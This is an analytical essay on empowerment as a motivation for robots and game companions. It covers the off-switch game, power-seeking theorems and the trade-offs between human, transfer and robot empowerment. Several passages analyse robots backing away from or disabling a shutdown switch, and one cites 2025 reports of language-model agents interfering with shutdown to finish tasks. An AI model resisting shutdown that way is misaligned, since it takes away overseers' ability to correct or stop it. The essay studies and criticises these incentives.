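People can reduce a robot's empowerment even without a shutdown mechanism. The follower robot came out of CORBYS, a European project. The project's description on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, notes that people "often act unpredictably". *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) describes empowerment as concerning intentional control and excluding variety that comes from randomness, so unpredictable people lower it just as unreliable actions do. A robot pushed about by a crowd may end up in many different places while having little control over which ones.

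Salge, Glackin and Polani, in *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (2013), tested this with two simulated discs on a flat surface. The first disc could turn by up to 45 degrees at each step, and it chose its turns to maximise its empowerment over four steps. The second disc started facing the first and, depending on the version, turned at random, moved in a straight line that the first could predict, or stayed fixed in place. For each starting position, they simulated 625 sequences of turns ten times each to see how reliably the first disc's choices determined its final position and speed.

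Empowerment fell substantially where the first disc might run into the randomly moving one, much less when the other disc was predictable, and only slightly when the other disc was fixed. When the first disc then moved freely from a range of starting points, only three of its paths ended in a collision with the unpredictable disc, while most hit the predictable one.

So the disc was avoiding uncertainty rather than collisions themselves. In this model the discs bounced off each other undamaged, and a bounce with a known result takes away little control. Salge and colleagues point out that the disc would avoid all collisions if they broke its motors. They concede that a designer who explicitly wants a robot to avoid obstacles would do better with an algorithm made for that purpose. Alternatively, the designer could alter the robot's model so that it expects to break down on contact, which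 would mean giving it a false belief to make it behave well.

The tendency is useful up to a point in robots that share space with people. A household robot would keep clear of a running child, but it would also keep clear of somebody whose movements it predicts badly because of a tremor or dementia, and that person may need its help more than anyone else in the house. Robot empowerment alone gives it little reason to avoid bumping into a person whose path it knows, unless the contact would damage the robot. Protection has to come from human empowerment or from a rule like the follower's one-metre circle.

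The avoidance depends on the robot's model and can fade as the model improves. Salge and colleagues suggest that a robot could work closer to people once it could predict clearly what they were about to do. A "trust" assumption had a similar effect on the fearful game companion in the previous section. But a robot that keeps away from strangers gets few chances to learn about them. Salge and Polani expect that such a robot might at first be averse to other agents, and conclude that it would need something like the socialisation of young animals and children. Someone who charged or repaired the robot would raise its empowerment and might attract it, provided the benefit fell within the time horizon. Without such benefits, Salge and Polani expect the robot to drift away from people over time.

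### A reason to stay out of reach

The main objection to robot empowerment is that it gives a robot a reason to stay where nobody can switch it off. In the 2017 simulation, for example, the robot's empowerment is higher outside the circle in which the person can shut it down. The person has more control over the robot at the edge of that circle, where the robot begins to lose its own. If the shutdown exists only to prevent contact, a robot that keeps away also prevents it. But if a person walks over to stop a robot that is flooding the kitchen, the robot would keep more empowerment by backing away.

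The grid formula gives a rough measure of this incentive. If the robot expects a 10% chance that someone will switch it off before its next move, it loses 0.23 of its 2.32 bits of empowerment. It would lose more, 0.32 bits, by standing beside a wall, so it would accept the risk to stay in the open. Above about 14%, it would prefer the wall. With a five-step horizon, the robot loses 0.59 of its 5.93 bits at the same 10% chance. The incentive grows with the likelihood that somebody wants to use the switch and with how far ahead the robot looks.

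Salge and Polani object that a kill switch which stops every motor is crude and can itself do harm, but this is a different danger. They want the robot to find a safer response by itself, which is reasonable when its model of the situation is right. People also need a switch for when the model is wrong, because the robot would then be using the same faulty model to search for a safer response.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would have a reason to leave its off switch working. In the game, a robot considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for a person to either let it proceed or switch it off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it does not know exactly what that is.

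To illustrate their argument with invented numbers, suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and the person stops the action only when it is bad, the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Leaving the decision to the person is therefore worth 4 more on average than acting at once, because the robot learns from the person's choice whether the action is good.

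The gain from waiting disappears when the robot has no doubts. If it is sure that the action is worth +10 and expects the person to press the switch by mistake one time in ten, waiting is worth 9 and acting at once is worth 10. Acting at once can be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give its passenger an off switch. They also show that if the robot treats the person as part of the environment and assumes the switch is pressed at random, waiting is never better than the better of the other two choices.

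Robot empowerment closely matches this last case, because the formula treats the person as part of the robot's surroundings. The robot may be unsure what its actions will do, but it is certain about what is worth having, so it cannot learn from a press of the switch that it was pursuing the wrong thing. Empowerment is zero bits when the robot is off and is never negative, so being off can never score higher than being on.

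The game is greatly simplified, with a single decision and a switch that is the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. If the robot could learn this in some other way, it might disable the switch first and find out afterwards. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) worked out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and described the original paper's assumptions about both as typically unrealistic. Too much uncertainty about what people want would also make the robot useless to them.

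### Shutdown and other goals

The problem would remain even if a designer left out robot empowerment, because a robot with any unfinished task has some reason to keep running. "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", as Stuart Russell put it in a remark that he, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat in their paper.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version of this. It considers agents that move among a finite number of states, each with a reward, and examines which behaviour is optimal for most ways of assigning the rewards. Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave. Suppose an agent could settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is "off". Of all the ways to assign four different rewards to these states, only a quarter give "off" the highest reward. In the rest, an agent that maximises its average reward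 over the long run stays on. The theorems extend this reasoning to many larger environments, including Pac-Man, where most reward functions make it best to avoid dying immediately.

Turner and colleagues say that their result does not prove that a superintelligent machine would seek power. It covers agents that act optimally and can observe everything relevant, which real systems rarely do, and designers do not pick rewards at random. Researchers who tested language-model agents in 2025 reported that some interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Those agents were not computing empowerment, so the reports are stronger evidence for the general worry that an agent with a task may resist shutdown than for the specific worry about empowerment.

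For most goals, then, avoiding shutdown is a side effect, but a robot that maximises its own empowerment has keeping its options open as its goal. However, Salge and Polani's robot looks only a few steps ahead, while Turner and colleagues' conclusions about shutdown concern agents that weigh the distant future. The robot might back away from an approaching hand, but it would not make long-term plans to prevent shutdown. Its short horizon makes it worse at protecting people from slow harm, but is a safeguard against that kind of planning.

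### Self-preservation for the person's sake

Salge and Polani have a reply to the objection, although they do not present it as one. People build robots to extend their own options, and a robot that has destroyed itself cannot do this. They therefore regard robot empowerment as a stand-in for long-run human empowerment. They conjecture that a robot with a good enough model and a long enough horizon would look after itself because the person will need it later. On this view, the robot's survival does not matter in itself, and a robot that did more harm than good would have no reason to keep itself running.

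Human empowerment gives the robot a reason to keep its off switch working. If a person on open ground can either take one of the usual five actions or switch the robot off, and can perceive that it is off, the switch adds a sixth outcome. This raises the person's empowerment from 2.32 to 2.58 bits, so a robot that disabled the switch would reduce that person's empowerment by 0.26 bits.

Yet 0.26 bits is a small loss to set against the robot's gain from disabling the switch. If a designer weighted the two equally over one step, the robot would disable the switch whenever the chance of a press exceeded about 11%, because its gain would then be larger than the person's loss. A designer can change the weights, but the robot's gain would still grow as the person became more likely to press the switch.

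A designer could drop the robot empowerment term and rely on the conjecture instead, but Salge and Polani have not tested the conjecture. It also requires a long horizon, and the lack of one was a safeguard. Relying on it leaves the robot to judge whether its survival serves the person. If the robot wrongly believes it is helping, it will calculate that the person is better off with it running and treat an attempt to switch it off as a mistake. It would then be like the robot in the off-switch game that has no doubts about what people want, because it is certain that human empowerment is the right measure. The previous section gave several cases, including pain and privacy, in which human empowerment is the wrong measure.

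A more ordinary precaution would be to keep the power cutoff separate from the planning software, as in Leu and colleagues' follower, where a separate circuit cut the power to the wheels. A planner cannot override such a circuit by assigning it a low value. It can still steer the robot away from situations that would trigger the circuit, as the follower's planner did with obstacles, so an emergency stop operated by people would have to work from anywhere in the room.

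## Responsiveness in place of obedience

A robot guided only by human empowerment and its own may drift away from the person and have no reason to come back. Salge and Polani added transfer empowerment partly to keep the robot at the person's service. In general, this is the channel capacity from one agent's actions to another agent's sensors. The 2017 proposal uses the direction from the person to the robot:

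E_T(r) = max I(A_h; S | r), with the maximum over all distributions p(a_h).

This is the formula for human empowerment with the robot's later sensor reading, S, in place of the person's. It measures how much the person's choice of action can affect the robot's reading. If the robot is behind a closed door and nothing the person does affects its reading, the value is 0 bits.

A robot that keeps transfer empowerment high stays in what Salge and Polani call operational proximity, meaning that the person can affect it even from a distance, for example by remote control from another building. Salge and Polani regard operational proximity as a precondition for any interaction, since a robot that is unaffected by anything a person does cannot respond to an order either. They claim that transfer empowerment captures some aspects of compliance, but not that it reproduces the Second Law.

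### The ring and the mirror

Salge and Polani mapped transfer empowerment in two simulations. In both, the person's actions are movements and the robot senses only its own position.

The first simulation uses the safety shutdown described in the previous section, which turns the robot off within a fixed distance of the person. The map shows slightly higher values in a ring around the person at that distance. A robot on the ring stops if the person steps towards it and keeps running if the person steps away, so the person's choice affects where the robot ends up. Much farther out, no step the person could take matters within the time horizon. Even on the ring, the influence is modest. It is at most 1 bit over a single step, because a robot that can only continue or halt has two possible readings.

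In the second simulation, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it has a clear line of sight. Values are now high wherever the robot can see the person and is outside the shutdown distance, and are highest some distance away. On the square grid, a robot that copies all five of the person's moves gives the person 2.32 bits of influence in one step. If an obstacle hides the person, the influence disappears, so a robot maximising this quantity would move back into view.

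The copying was part of the set-up, so the map shows where a robot that already responds should stand. It does not show that a robot would work out for itself that it ought to respond. Salge and Polani also acknowledge that the standard calculation cannot formally include an agent that reacts to another agent within the time horizon, because it fixes the actions in advance. For human empowerment, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues later used a form that allows such reactions. In this form, each of the person's actions may depend on everything that has happened so far, and the robot's way of behaving is part of the channel.

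### Direct influence and influence through a reaction

The ring comes from direct influence, because the person's approach triggers the shutdown regardless of what the robot decides. Pushing the robot or closing a door in front of it is also direct influence. In the mirroring simulation, the person influences the robot through its reaction. The person steps left, the robot sees this and moves, and the move changes the robot's next position reading.

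Only influence through the robot's reactions rewards it for responding reliably. How far a push moves the robot depends on its weight and wheels, so it can increase this direct influence only by changing its situation, for example by coming closer. But it can increase influence through its reactions by changing how it reacts.

Suppose a person across the room can make four gestures, and the robot senses only its own position. If the robot ignores the gestures, transfer empowerment is 0 bits. If it makes a different move for each one, the value is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If it makes the matching move nine times out of ten and otherwise picks one of the other three at random, the value falls to 1.37 bits. A robot can therefore increase transfer empowerment by responding to the gestures, and by responding to each one consistently.

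This result depends on which sensor readings the designer includes in the formula. If they include a camera image of the person, four gestures that the robot can tell apart give 2 bits of transfer empowerment even if the robot never moves. Salge and Polani note that if the person and the robot could both sense everything, transfer empowerment would equal human empowerment. To reward the robot for responding, the designer has to leave the image of the person out of the formula, although the robot still needs it to see the gestures.

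When the robot reacts consistently, the person can learn the pattern and use it to direct the robot. For example, someone who notices that the robot steps left whenever they do can step left on purpose to move it. Salge and Polani call such actions "proto-gestures" and suggest that people could build a command language from them, though they concede that this is far from giving spoken orders.

Such commands also extend what the person can do. If each of four gestures makes the robot do something different that the person can see, a person on open ground can produce nine outcomes instead of five, and human empowerment rises from 2.32 to 3.17 bits.

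A robot that copies a person's every movement treats each one as a command, so a person who steps left to pick up a cup also moves the robot. Asimov's Second Law applies to orders, and a step is an order only if the person means it as one. The empowerment formula does not include intentions, so a robot that sensibly ignored movements not meant as orders could score lower than one that reacted to all of them.

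### Why the influence should run from person to robot

The game companion of Guckelsberger and colleagues used transfer empowerment in the opposite direction, from the companion's actions to the player's senses, and this also kept the companion and player together. *AvE* (2020), a paper on robot assistance, calls the direction Salge and Polani chose in 2017 "human-centric". Salge and Polani give two reasons for preferring it.

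Where a robot's influence on a person works through the person's reactions, it depends on those reactions being reliable. The robot cannot redesign the person, and Salge and Polani think that people should not have to adapt their behaviour to the robot. A robot maximising its influence on a person's senses might also pester them, for example with sudden noises, which change what they hear.

They also argue that control over a shared variable is a limited resource. If a person and a robot can both open or close a door, and the person's choice always prevails, the person has 1 bit of control over the door and the robot has none. The values are reversed if the robot's choice always prevails. If chance decides whose choice counts, and neither can predict the other, each has only 0.19 bits. In the shutdown simulation, the robot's own empowerment begins to drop exactly where transfer empowerment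 is higher. A robot that maximised its influence on the person would have an incentive to take control away from them.

This trade-off is weaker when the person's control depends on how the robot reacts. A robot that copies every step loses none of its own empowerment, because it could stop copying at any time. A robot that maximised both quantities would do best where it could see the person but was beyond immediate reach of the shutdown, and the mirroring map has its highest values in such places. Maximising both favours compliance that the robot could withdraw, rather than a switch that works whether or not the robot cooperates.

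### Four gestures and the Second Law

Obedience requires the robot to do what an order means. In this constructed example, a person has four gestures with agreed meanings, and four robots respond to them differently.

| Robot | "Come" | "Go back" | "Left" | "Right" | Transfer empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | comes | goes back | goes left | goes right | 2 bits |
| Contrary | goes back | comes | goes right | goes left | 2 bits |
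| Stuck | comes | comes | comes | comes | 0 bits |
| Random | any move | any move | any move | any move | 0 bits |

Only the first robot satisfies the Second Law, but transfer empowerment scores the first two equally because it rewards consistency regardless of meaning. Salge and Polani note that the calculation does not depend on how well the robot's actions match the person's, as long as the robot keeps responding in the same way.

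Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a related result about how much information an outcome carries about a person's goal. In their example, a person uses an interface to pursue one of two outcomes. The interface produces the chosen outcome 90% of the time and otherwise fails in the same way whichever outcome was chosen, so the result carries 0.9 bits of information about the goal. Swapping the connections, so that pursuing either outcome produces the other 90% of the time, leaves the information at 0.9 bits but reduces the person's chance of success from 90% to zero. They conclude that no score unaffected by such relabelling can guarantee that people get what they want.

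The same gap appears when the person changes the rules a machine follows instead of directing its movements. *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, an online post inspired by empowerment, uses channel capacity to measure how far a person can modify an AI system's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. According to the post, a system could score high even if it adopted the opposite of whatever policy the person specified. A reader added that the score could be nearly perfect even if the person could choose freely only among bad policies. The post's example of a machine that would not count as very correctable is one with a fixed policy of mirroring a person's jumps. The robot in the 2017 simulation has this limitation, because the person can steer it by moving but has no movement that tells it to stop mirroring.

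### How far learning helps

A defender of transfer empowerment can reply that people can learn any consistent mapping. English speakers had to learn the word "left", whose sound has no natural connection with a direction. Similarly, the owner of the contrary robot could learn to beckon when they wanted it to go away. Practice would not help with the random robot. Consistency is therefore necessary for control, and transfer empowerment detects it.

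An experiment in *First Contact* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022) supports part of this reply. Twelve people used a mouse to steer a cursor to targets on a screen, and software rotated the direction of each movement. A rotation still gives each mouse movement its own result, so it removes none of the user's possible control. Yet people found random rotations hard to use. They moved the cursor away from the target at first, swung it back and forth around the target, or got it stuck at the edge of the screen. Each random rotation lasted only ten attempts, so longer practice might have helped.

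Reddy and colleagues then let the software adjust the angle, using a score designed to fall when people's commands became erratic. The software tended to settle either on the normal mouse or on a half-turn, which reverses every direction and which people found easy to understand and compensate for. So a robot that does the opposite of each command may be one of the easier ones to learn, while other consistent mappings are much harder, even though channel capacity is the same for all of them. The score favoured usable mappings over confusing ones, but it did not reliably favour the normal mouse over the reversed one.

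Learning takes time that people sometimes don't have. A visitor who raises a hand to stop an approaching robot may discover too late that the gesture means "come". Someone with dementia may never learn an unfamiliar mapping. Learning also doesn't help if the robot lacks the response a person needs. A robot that answers four gestures with four lamp colours scores 2 bits if its sensor reading includes the lamp's colour, but nobody can use it to fetch a glass of water.

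A designer could start from gestures that people already understand and let the robot adapt from there. This would make the robot safer for visitors, but the designer would have to supply a list of what the gestures mean. Part of the case for empowerment was that it needs no such list.

### Harmful orders

Transfer empowerment does not require obedience, but it also lacks the Second Law's exception for orders that would break the First. Suppose one of the four gestures means "push that person over", and the robot refuses by standing still. If no other gesture makes it stand still, the refusal is a fourth distinct response and transfer empowerment remains at 2 bits. If another gesture already means "stay", two gestures produce the same response and the value falls to log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. This loss of 0.42 bits does not depend on how bad the push would be.

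Any reason for the robot not to push someone has to come from human empowerment, provided the robot takes the victim into account. Human empowerment can then conflict with responsiveness, even when the robot refuses a command for the user's own good. Reddy and colleagues found an example in data from a game in which players land a spacecraft. An assistant prevented crashes by ignoring a large share of the players' commands. This reduced the players' immediate influence, so the assistant looked unresponsive over a short horizon, but it increased their later influence because the craft was still flying.

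*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines what it means for a system to follow a person's instructions without improperly influencing that person. It shows that a system meeting its definition of "shutdown instructability" shuts down when appropriate, preserves the user's autonomy and avoids harming the user. Transfer empowerment cannot offer these guarantees. But the definition relies on instructions, and Salge and Polani wanted a measure that a robot could use without understanding instructions.

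### Training agents to react to each other

Salge later helped test transfer empowerment in agents that learn by trial and error. Agents trained together often come to expect particular behaviour from their partners instead of reacting to what the partners do, so they may fail when a partner changes. To discourage this, *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2022) added transfer empowerment to the reward the agents received for their task.

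They measured influence on the partner's next action instead of on its sensors:

E_k→j(s) = max I(A_k at time t; A_j at time t + 1 | s).

Here agent k acts first, agent j acts next, and s is the current state. A signal that the partner sees but ignores no longer counts, which avoids the problem of the robot that watches gestures through a camera but never moves.

Each simulation had a speaker, which knew the target, and a listener, which had to reach it. The speaker could send one symbol at a time, and the listener could move in four directions or wait. There were three tasks:

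- In the simple task, there were three coloured landmarks and three symbols, so the speaker could use one symbol for each landmark.
- In the challenging task, there were six landmarks without colours and only five symbols, so the speaker did better to give directions and update them as the listener moved.
- The hard task added six obstacles and hid the landmarks from the listener.

Van der Heiden and colleagues compared transfer empowerment with the same learning algorithm without the extra reward, and with "social influence", an earlier method that rewards the influence agents actually have on each other. Transfer empowerment rewards potential influence, so an agent can earn a high reward without constantly varying its actions to show that its partner will respond. After 10,000 training episodes, the team tested the agents on 100 more. In the results, lower numbers are better.

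| Training method | Distance to target, simple | Distance, challenging | Distance, hard | Obstacle collisions, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.221 | 0.440 | 0.520 | 0.603 |
| Social influence | 0.716 | 0.949 | 1.076 | 0.220 |
| Transfer empowerment | 0.414 | 0.460 | 0.440 | 0.266 |

In the hard task, transfer empowerment reduced the listener's distance from the target by about 15% and collisions by more than half compared with standard training. It made little difference in the challenging task, and in the simple one it left the listener nearly twice as far from the target. The team had wanted an extra reward that would not interfere with a good strategy, and transfer empowerment did not meet that condition in the simple task. Social influence produced the fewest collisions, but its listener stayed more than twice as far from the target as the listeners trained with the other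 two methods.

The trained listeners also differed in how they responded to symbols. When the researchers repeated a single symbol to the listener trained with transfer empowerment, it moved steadily in one direction, except that one symbol made it wait. The speaker in effect had a command for "stop", much like the gesture language that Salge and Polani imagined for people and robots. The standard listener never used the waiting action in the hard task.

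The reward for reaching the target made these commands useful. Van der Heiden and colleagues say that transfer empowerment does not measure whether a reaction is good, so they relied on the task reward to select good ones. The results support using transfer empowerment as a supplement to a task reward, though the learning curves average only three training runs. The study also did not test the listener with an unfamiliar partner, although transfer empowerment was added to help it cope with changes in a partner's behaviour. Both partners were programs that had learned together, so neither had to work out an unfamiliar mapping the way a person with a new robot would.

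## Combining the three quantities when they conflict

The moves that maximise human, transfer and robot empowerment often differ. Following someone into a narrow corridor keeps a robot within that person's influence but reduces what the robot can do. Shielding someone from a shot may preserve that person's options but end the robot's own. A robot that uses all three therefore needs a rule for choosing between them.

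One such rule is coupled empowerment maximisation. The agent predicts each quantity for every action it could take, multiplies each by a fixed weight, and picks the action with the highest sum. *Supportive and Antagonistic Behaviour in Distributed Computational Creativity via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues, 2016) sets out the rule for programs that draw or make music with people. Its general formula covers any number of agents. A positive weight on another agent's empowerment is meant to produce support, and a negative weight antagonism. The paper reported no experiment, but the dungeon game of the same year used the rule.

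### The companion's rule

Designers usually script game companions by hand, and the scripts fail when the game changes in ways nobody planned for. Guckelsberger and colleagues wanted a companion that would behave sensibly anyway, so they avoided duties tied to a particular goal. They settled on three general ones:

1. Keep the player able to go on playing, and act against anything that limits them.
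2. Support the player's progress without hindering it, and stay where support is possible.
3. Preserve itself and its ability to act, in order to support the player in the long term.

The companion's policy turns these duties into a sum:

choose a to maximise α_P ⟨E_P⟩ + α_T ⟨E_T⟩ + α_C ⟨E_C⟩.

Here E_P is the player's empowerment, E_C is the companion's, and E_T is transfer empowerment, which in this game is measured from the companion's actions to the player's senses. The angle brackets average over the states that action a might lead to, and each α is a weight.

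Guckelsberger and colleagues gave the player's empowerment a weight of 0.5, transfer empowerment 0.3 and the companion's empowerment 0.2. They wanted the weights to reflect the order of the duties, and found the exact values by experiment. The lookahead was two of an agent's own turns.

In each round the player acts first, then the companion, then the enemies. Characters can move one step, shoot or do nothing. Enemies always chase or shoot at the nearest non-enemy character, so the companion can predict them exactly, but it can't predict the player. For each of its possible actions, the companion predicts the enemies' response and calculates the player's resulting empowerment. It then averages over the player's possible next actions to calculate its own empowerment and transfer empowerment at its following turn.

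### Scenes from the dungeon

In the first scene, where an enemy is about to shoot the player, the companion shoots the enemy even if the enemy poses no threat to the companion. It does so whenever the weight on player empowerment is above zero, whatever the weights on the other two quantities. Player empowerment is also high when the companion stands between the enemy and the player, where its body would stop the bullet.

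In the same scene, the companion ignored lost health points until injury reduced the player's ability to act. Guckelsberger and colleagues regard the fix for this as a substitute for a longer lookahead, since a companion that looked far enough ahead would take the spare points into account.

In the corridor scene, the companion's own empowerment conflicts with its duty to stay useful. The player walks through a narrow passage from one room to another. A companion that maximised only its own empowerment would stay in the middle of the first room, because the passage walls would block most of its moves. When the sum includes transfer empowerment, the companion follows the player. Guckelsberger and colleagues report that this works when the transfer weight is at least 0.3, and they chose that minimum value.

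The plain square grid illustrates the arithmetic, although the game's values differ. Moving from open ground into a one-cell-wide passage reduces the companion's two-step empowerment from 3.70 to 2.32 bits. With a weight of 0.2 on that empowerment, the move lowers the companion's score by 0.28 points. To offset this, transfer empowerment must rise by 0.92 bits if its weight is 0.3, or by 2.76 bits if its weight is 0.1. A companion with too low a transfer weight would stop at the mouth of the passage, held there by two opposing pressures much as Speedy was at the selenium pool.

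A third scene tests whether the companion gets in the player's way. When the companion stands directly beside the player, each blocks one of the other's moves, so player empowerment and the companion's own empowerment are both low. These two terms alone would drive the companion away from the player. Transfer empowerment draws it back, and it settles on the cells diagonal to the player, from which it either leads or follows.

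In the same scene, the companion avoided its player because, in its model, the player acts at random. Salge described this to Quanta Magazine as assuming that the player is "kind of a psychopath". A random player with six possible actions shoots one time in six, so a companion that would die from one shot loses a sixth of its expected empowerment by standing in front of the player.

The trust assumption removes a player action from the prediction if three conditions hold:

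- The companion has some empowerment before the action.
- The action would reduce it to zero.
- The probability of that result is above a set threshold.

Actions that are unlikely to be fatal are kept because they may greatly benefit the player. Shots that would only wound are also kept. Guckelsberger and colleagues consider some assumption of this kind strictly necessary for supportive behaviour, but call the health repair a convenience. They would prefer a graded version, in which the companion considers an action more likely the better it is for both characters.

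Salge and Polani suggest that with a trust assumption, a real robot could concentrate on actual threats instead of guarding against malicious or careless people. But careless people are an actual threat to a robot on a factory floor. Pressing the off switch also reduces the robot's empowerment to zero, so the trust assumption would exclude that action from the robot's prediction of what its owner will do next. The robot would have less reason to back away, which is welcome, but only because it wrongly predicted that it would be left on.

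### Two threats at once

In the last scene, the duties conflict directly. One enemy threatens the companion and another threatens the player, who can survive a hit. The companion first escapes its own attacker, even though this means the player will be hurt. It then kills the player's enemy before that enemy can kill the player. The companion and the remaining enemy chase each other until the companion shoots the enemy.

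When Guckelsberger and colleagues started the same scene with the player on one health point, the companion gave up its life to save the player, both with the standard weights and with higher weights on the player. The companion had no rule about when to make a sacrifice. It acted differently this time because of what the player stood to lose.

Salge and Polani, who retell the first version, acknowledge that it breaks the strict order of Asimov's laws. They argue that it may still be in the player's rational interest, since the player loses only a health point and keeps a living companion. This depends on whether the companion is right that one shot will do no serious damage.

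All of this evidence is qualitative. Guckelsberger and colleagues designed the scenes, watched what the companion did and judged whether it had fulfilled its duties. When a scene revealed a fault, they added a repair and kept it for the scenes that followed, which is more disciplined than fixing each scene separately. But they chose the weights to work in these scenes, so the scenes cannot show how well the weights would work elsewhere. They warned that the exact values might fail in another game, and they left tests of how people enjoy playing with the companion to future work.

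### Reversing the sign

*New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) turned the companion into an adversary by giving the player's empowerment a negative weight. The standard weights were 0.5 for the adversary's own empowerment, −0.5 for the player's and 0.1 for transfer, with a lookahead of three steps. The experimenters controlled the player and changed the level and the characters' abilities to see how the adversary would adapt.

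Changing the weights changed how the adversary behaved. In an arena split by a wall, an adversary that could shoot and had the standard weights stayed in its own half and killed the player only if the player came in. The researchers called it an opportunist. When they doubled the negative weight on the player's empowerment and cut the weight on the adversary's own empowerment almost to zero, the adversary left its half and hunted the player down, and they called it a daredevil.

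The most striking behaviour occurred in a scenario with a platform surrounded by lava, which takes one health point per turn. An adversary that could only walk crowded the player to restrict their movement. When it could also push, it shoved the player into the lava and blocked every way back. When it could also heal the player, which adversaries in games can seldom do, it still pushed them in. But once they were close to death, it healed them to keep them alive, always with too little health to reach the platform.

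The adversary's own empowerment term caused the healing, because the adversary can control a living player. With less weight on that term, the adversary let the player die. A robot's self-preservation term can likewise reward control over a person if the robot's sensors register the effects of that control. In the companion, a positive weight on the player's empowerment works against this incentive, so the outcome depends on which term is larger.

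In a third level, the adversary could fire distant turrets by standing on triggers. It chose the trigger for whichever turret the player was passing, and waited between triggers when the player was between turrets. When the player came near, it left the triggers and attacked directly, or shot from a distance if it had only one health point. The formula has no terms for lava, healing or turrets, so these results support the claim that empowerment adapts to new circumstances without being rewritten.

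The companion and adversary papers provide less evidence of how well the approach works. Guckelsberger's doctoral thesis, *Intrinsic Motivation in Computational Creativity Applied to Videogames* (2020), describes them as "qualitative, observational vignette studies". A master's thesis that he advised at Aalto University, *A quantitative study of interactions between coupled empowerment maximising and general game playing agents*, instead used scores from 39,240 runs of a test game on 120 maps with varying rules. A planning program acted as the player, alongside characters with three different weight settings.

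The player scored fewer points alongside the character meant to be antagonistic than alongside one that acted at random, so that setting worked. The supportive setting did not produce supportive behaviour. This weakens the case for the companion considerably, because the scores come from many maps and the earlier evidence from a handful of scenes. It does not refute the companion, because the thesis used only one game, with a program as the player, and a companion may keep a player's options open without raising a score that rewards something else. But Guckelsberger and colleagues had proposed that raising a player's empowerment would help the player reach their goals.

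### Why a strict ranking collapses

The companion's weights were set by trial and error, and Guckelsberger and colleagues suggested two ways to avoid this in other games. One was to let a game-playing program try many weights and keep those that worked best. This suits a game, where the player can die thousands of times without harming anyone. The other was to rank the quantities, so that the companion would first maximise the player's empowerment, then transfer empowerment, then its own empowerment.

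Asimov's laws also suggest a ranking. Under a strict ranking, a lower-ranked quantity would matter only when the robot's moves tie on every quantity above it. Salge and Polani rejected this approach a year later. They argued that the robot's available moves will nearly always differ at least slightly in their effect on human empowerment. If one move leaves a person with 2.301 bits and another leaves them with 2.300, the robot must take the first, even if that move destroys the robot. In practice, the robot would therefore maximise human empowerment alone.

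Exact ties occur in simple worlds. In the flat part of the laser map, for example, a robot that ranks the quantities would act on transfer empowerment and come closer. Their argument is stronger in a real house, where the robot's position always slightly affects the chance that somebody trips.

Asimov's ranking avoids the collapse because his First Law is a prohibition. Most actions harm nobody, so they all pass, and the lower laws can decide between them. A quantity to be maximised has no pass mark. A designer could supply one by treating small differences as ties, but this causes trouble of its own. Suppose that differences of up to 0.1 bits in human empowerment count as ties, which robot empowerment then settles:

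| Move | Human empowerment | Robot empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.30 bits | 0 bits |
| B | 2.22 bits | 1 bit |
| C | 2.14 bits | 2 bits |

B beats A because the person's loss is within the tolerance and the robot gains. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C because the person's two losses add up to 0.16 bits, which exceeds the tolerance, so the robot has no best move. The designer can avoid this circle by comparing every move with the one that is best for the person, in which case the robot takes B. Somebody still has to choose the tolerance, and that choice is as arbitrary as choosing a weight.

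Salge and Polani also thought that a strict ranking gives the wrong answer even when a robot can follow it. They imagine a robot that must either scratch one person or allow the destruction of every robot on Earth, all of them peaceful. Read strictly, the Three Laws require it to let the robots be destroyed. Salge and Polani expect most people to think that preventing some small harms does not justify such a loss.

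A defender of Asimov could reply that the First Law also forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction. A world that suddenly lost all its robots would have fewer machines to rescue people, so both options break the First Law and the strict reading does not settle the matter. Salge and Polani base their conjecture about long horizons on the same fact.

### What the weights buy

A weighted sum lets a large loss in one quantity outweigh a tiny gain in another. The following example is constructed, and uses the companion's weights. An enemy fires at the player, and the companion can either dodge or throw itself in the way and die. In the first case, dodging leaves the player able to act, with 2.0 bits. The companion keeps 2.0 bits of its own and 1.0 bit of transfer empowerment, for a total of

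0.5 × 2.0 + 0.2 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 1.7.

Shielding preserves only the player's 2.3 bits of empowerment, for a weighted total of 0.5 × 2.3 = 1.15. Dodging scores higher, so the companion dodges. Under a strict ranking, the companion would shield the player and die to preserve 0.3 more bits of the player's empowerment.

| Case | Total for dodging | Total for shielding | The companion's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
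| The player survives the shot with 2.0 bits | 1.70 | 1.15 | Dodge |
| The shot would kill the player | 0.40 | 1.15 | Shield |
| The shot would kill the player, and the companion's body is worth 10 bits | 2.00 | 1.15 | Dodge |
| The shot would kill a player who is already down to a quarter of full health | 0.40 | 0.25 | Dodge |

The first two rows match the behaviour in the dungeon, where the companion accepted an injury to the player but not the player's death. But dodging is the better choice unless it would leave the player with less than 0.9 bits. Under the health repair, a player with five moves has 1.00 bit at half health, so the companion would let a single shot take half the player's health to avoid its own death.

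In the third row, the companion lets the player die because the companion has more options to lose. When only one of the two can survive, these weights favour the player as long as the companion's empowerment is less than two and a half times the player's. In this example the limit is 5.75 bits, or about 54 distinguishable outcomes compared with the player's five. A machine with several arms and fine sensors could easily exceed that, so a hardware upgrade could reverse the order of priority even if the designer chose the weights to put people first.

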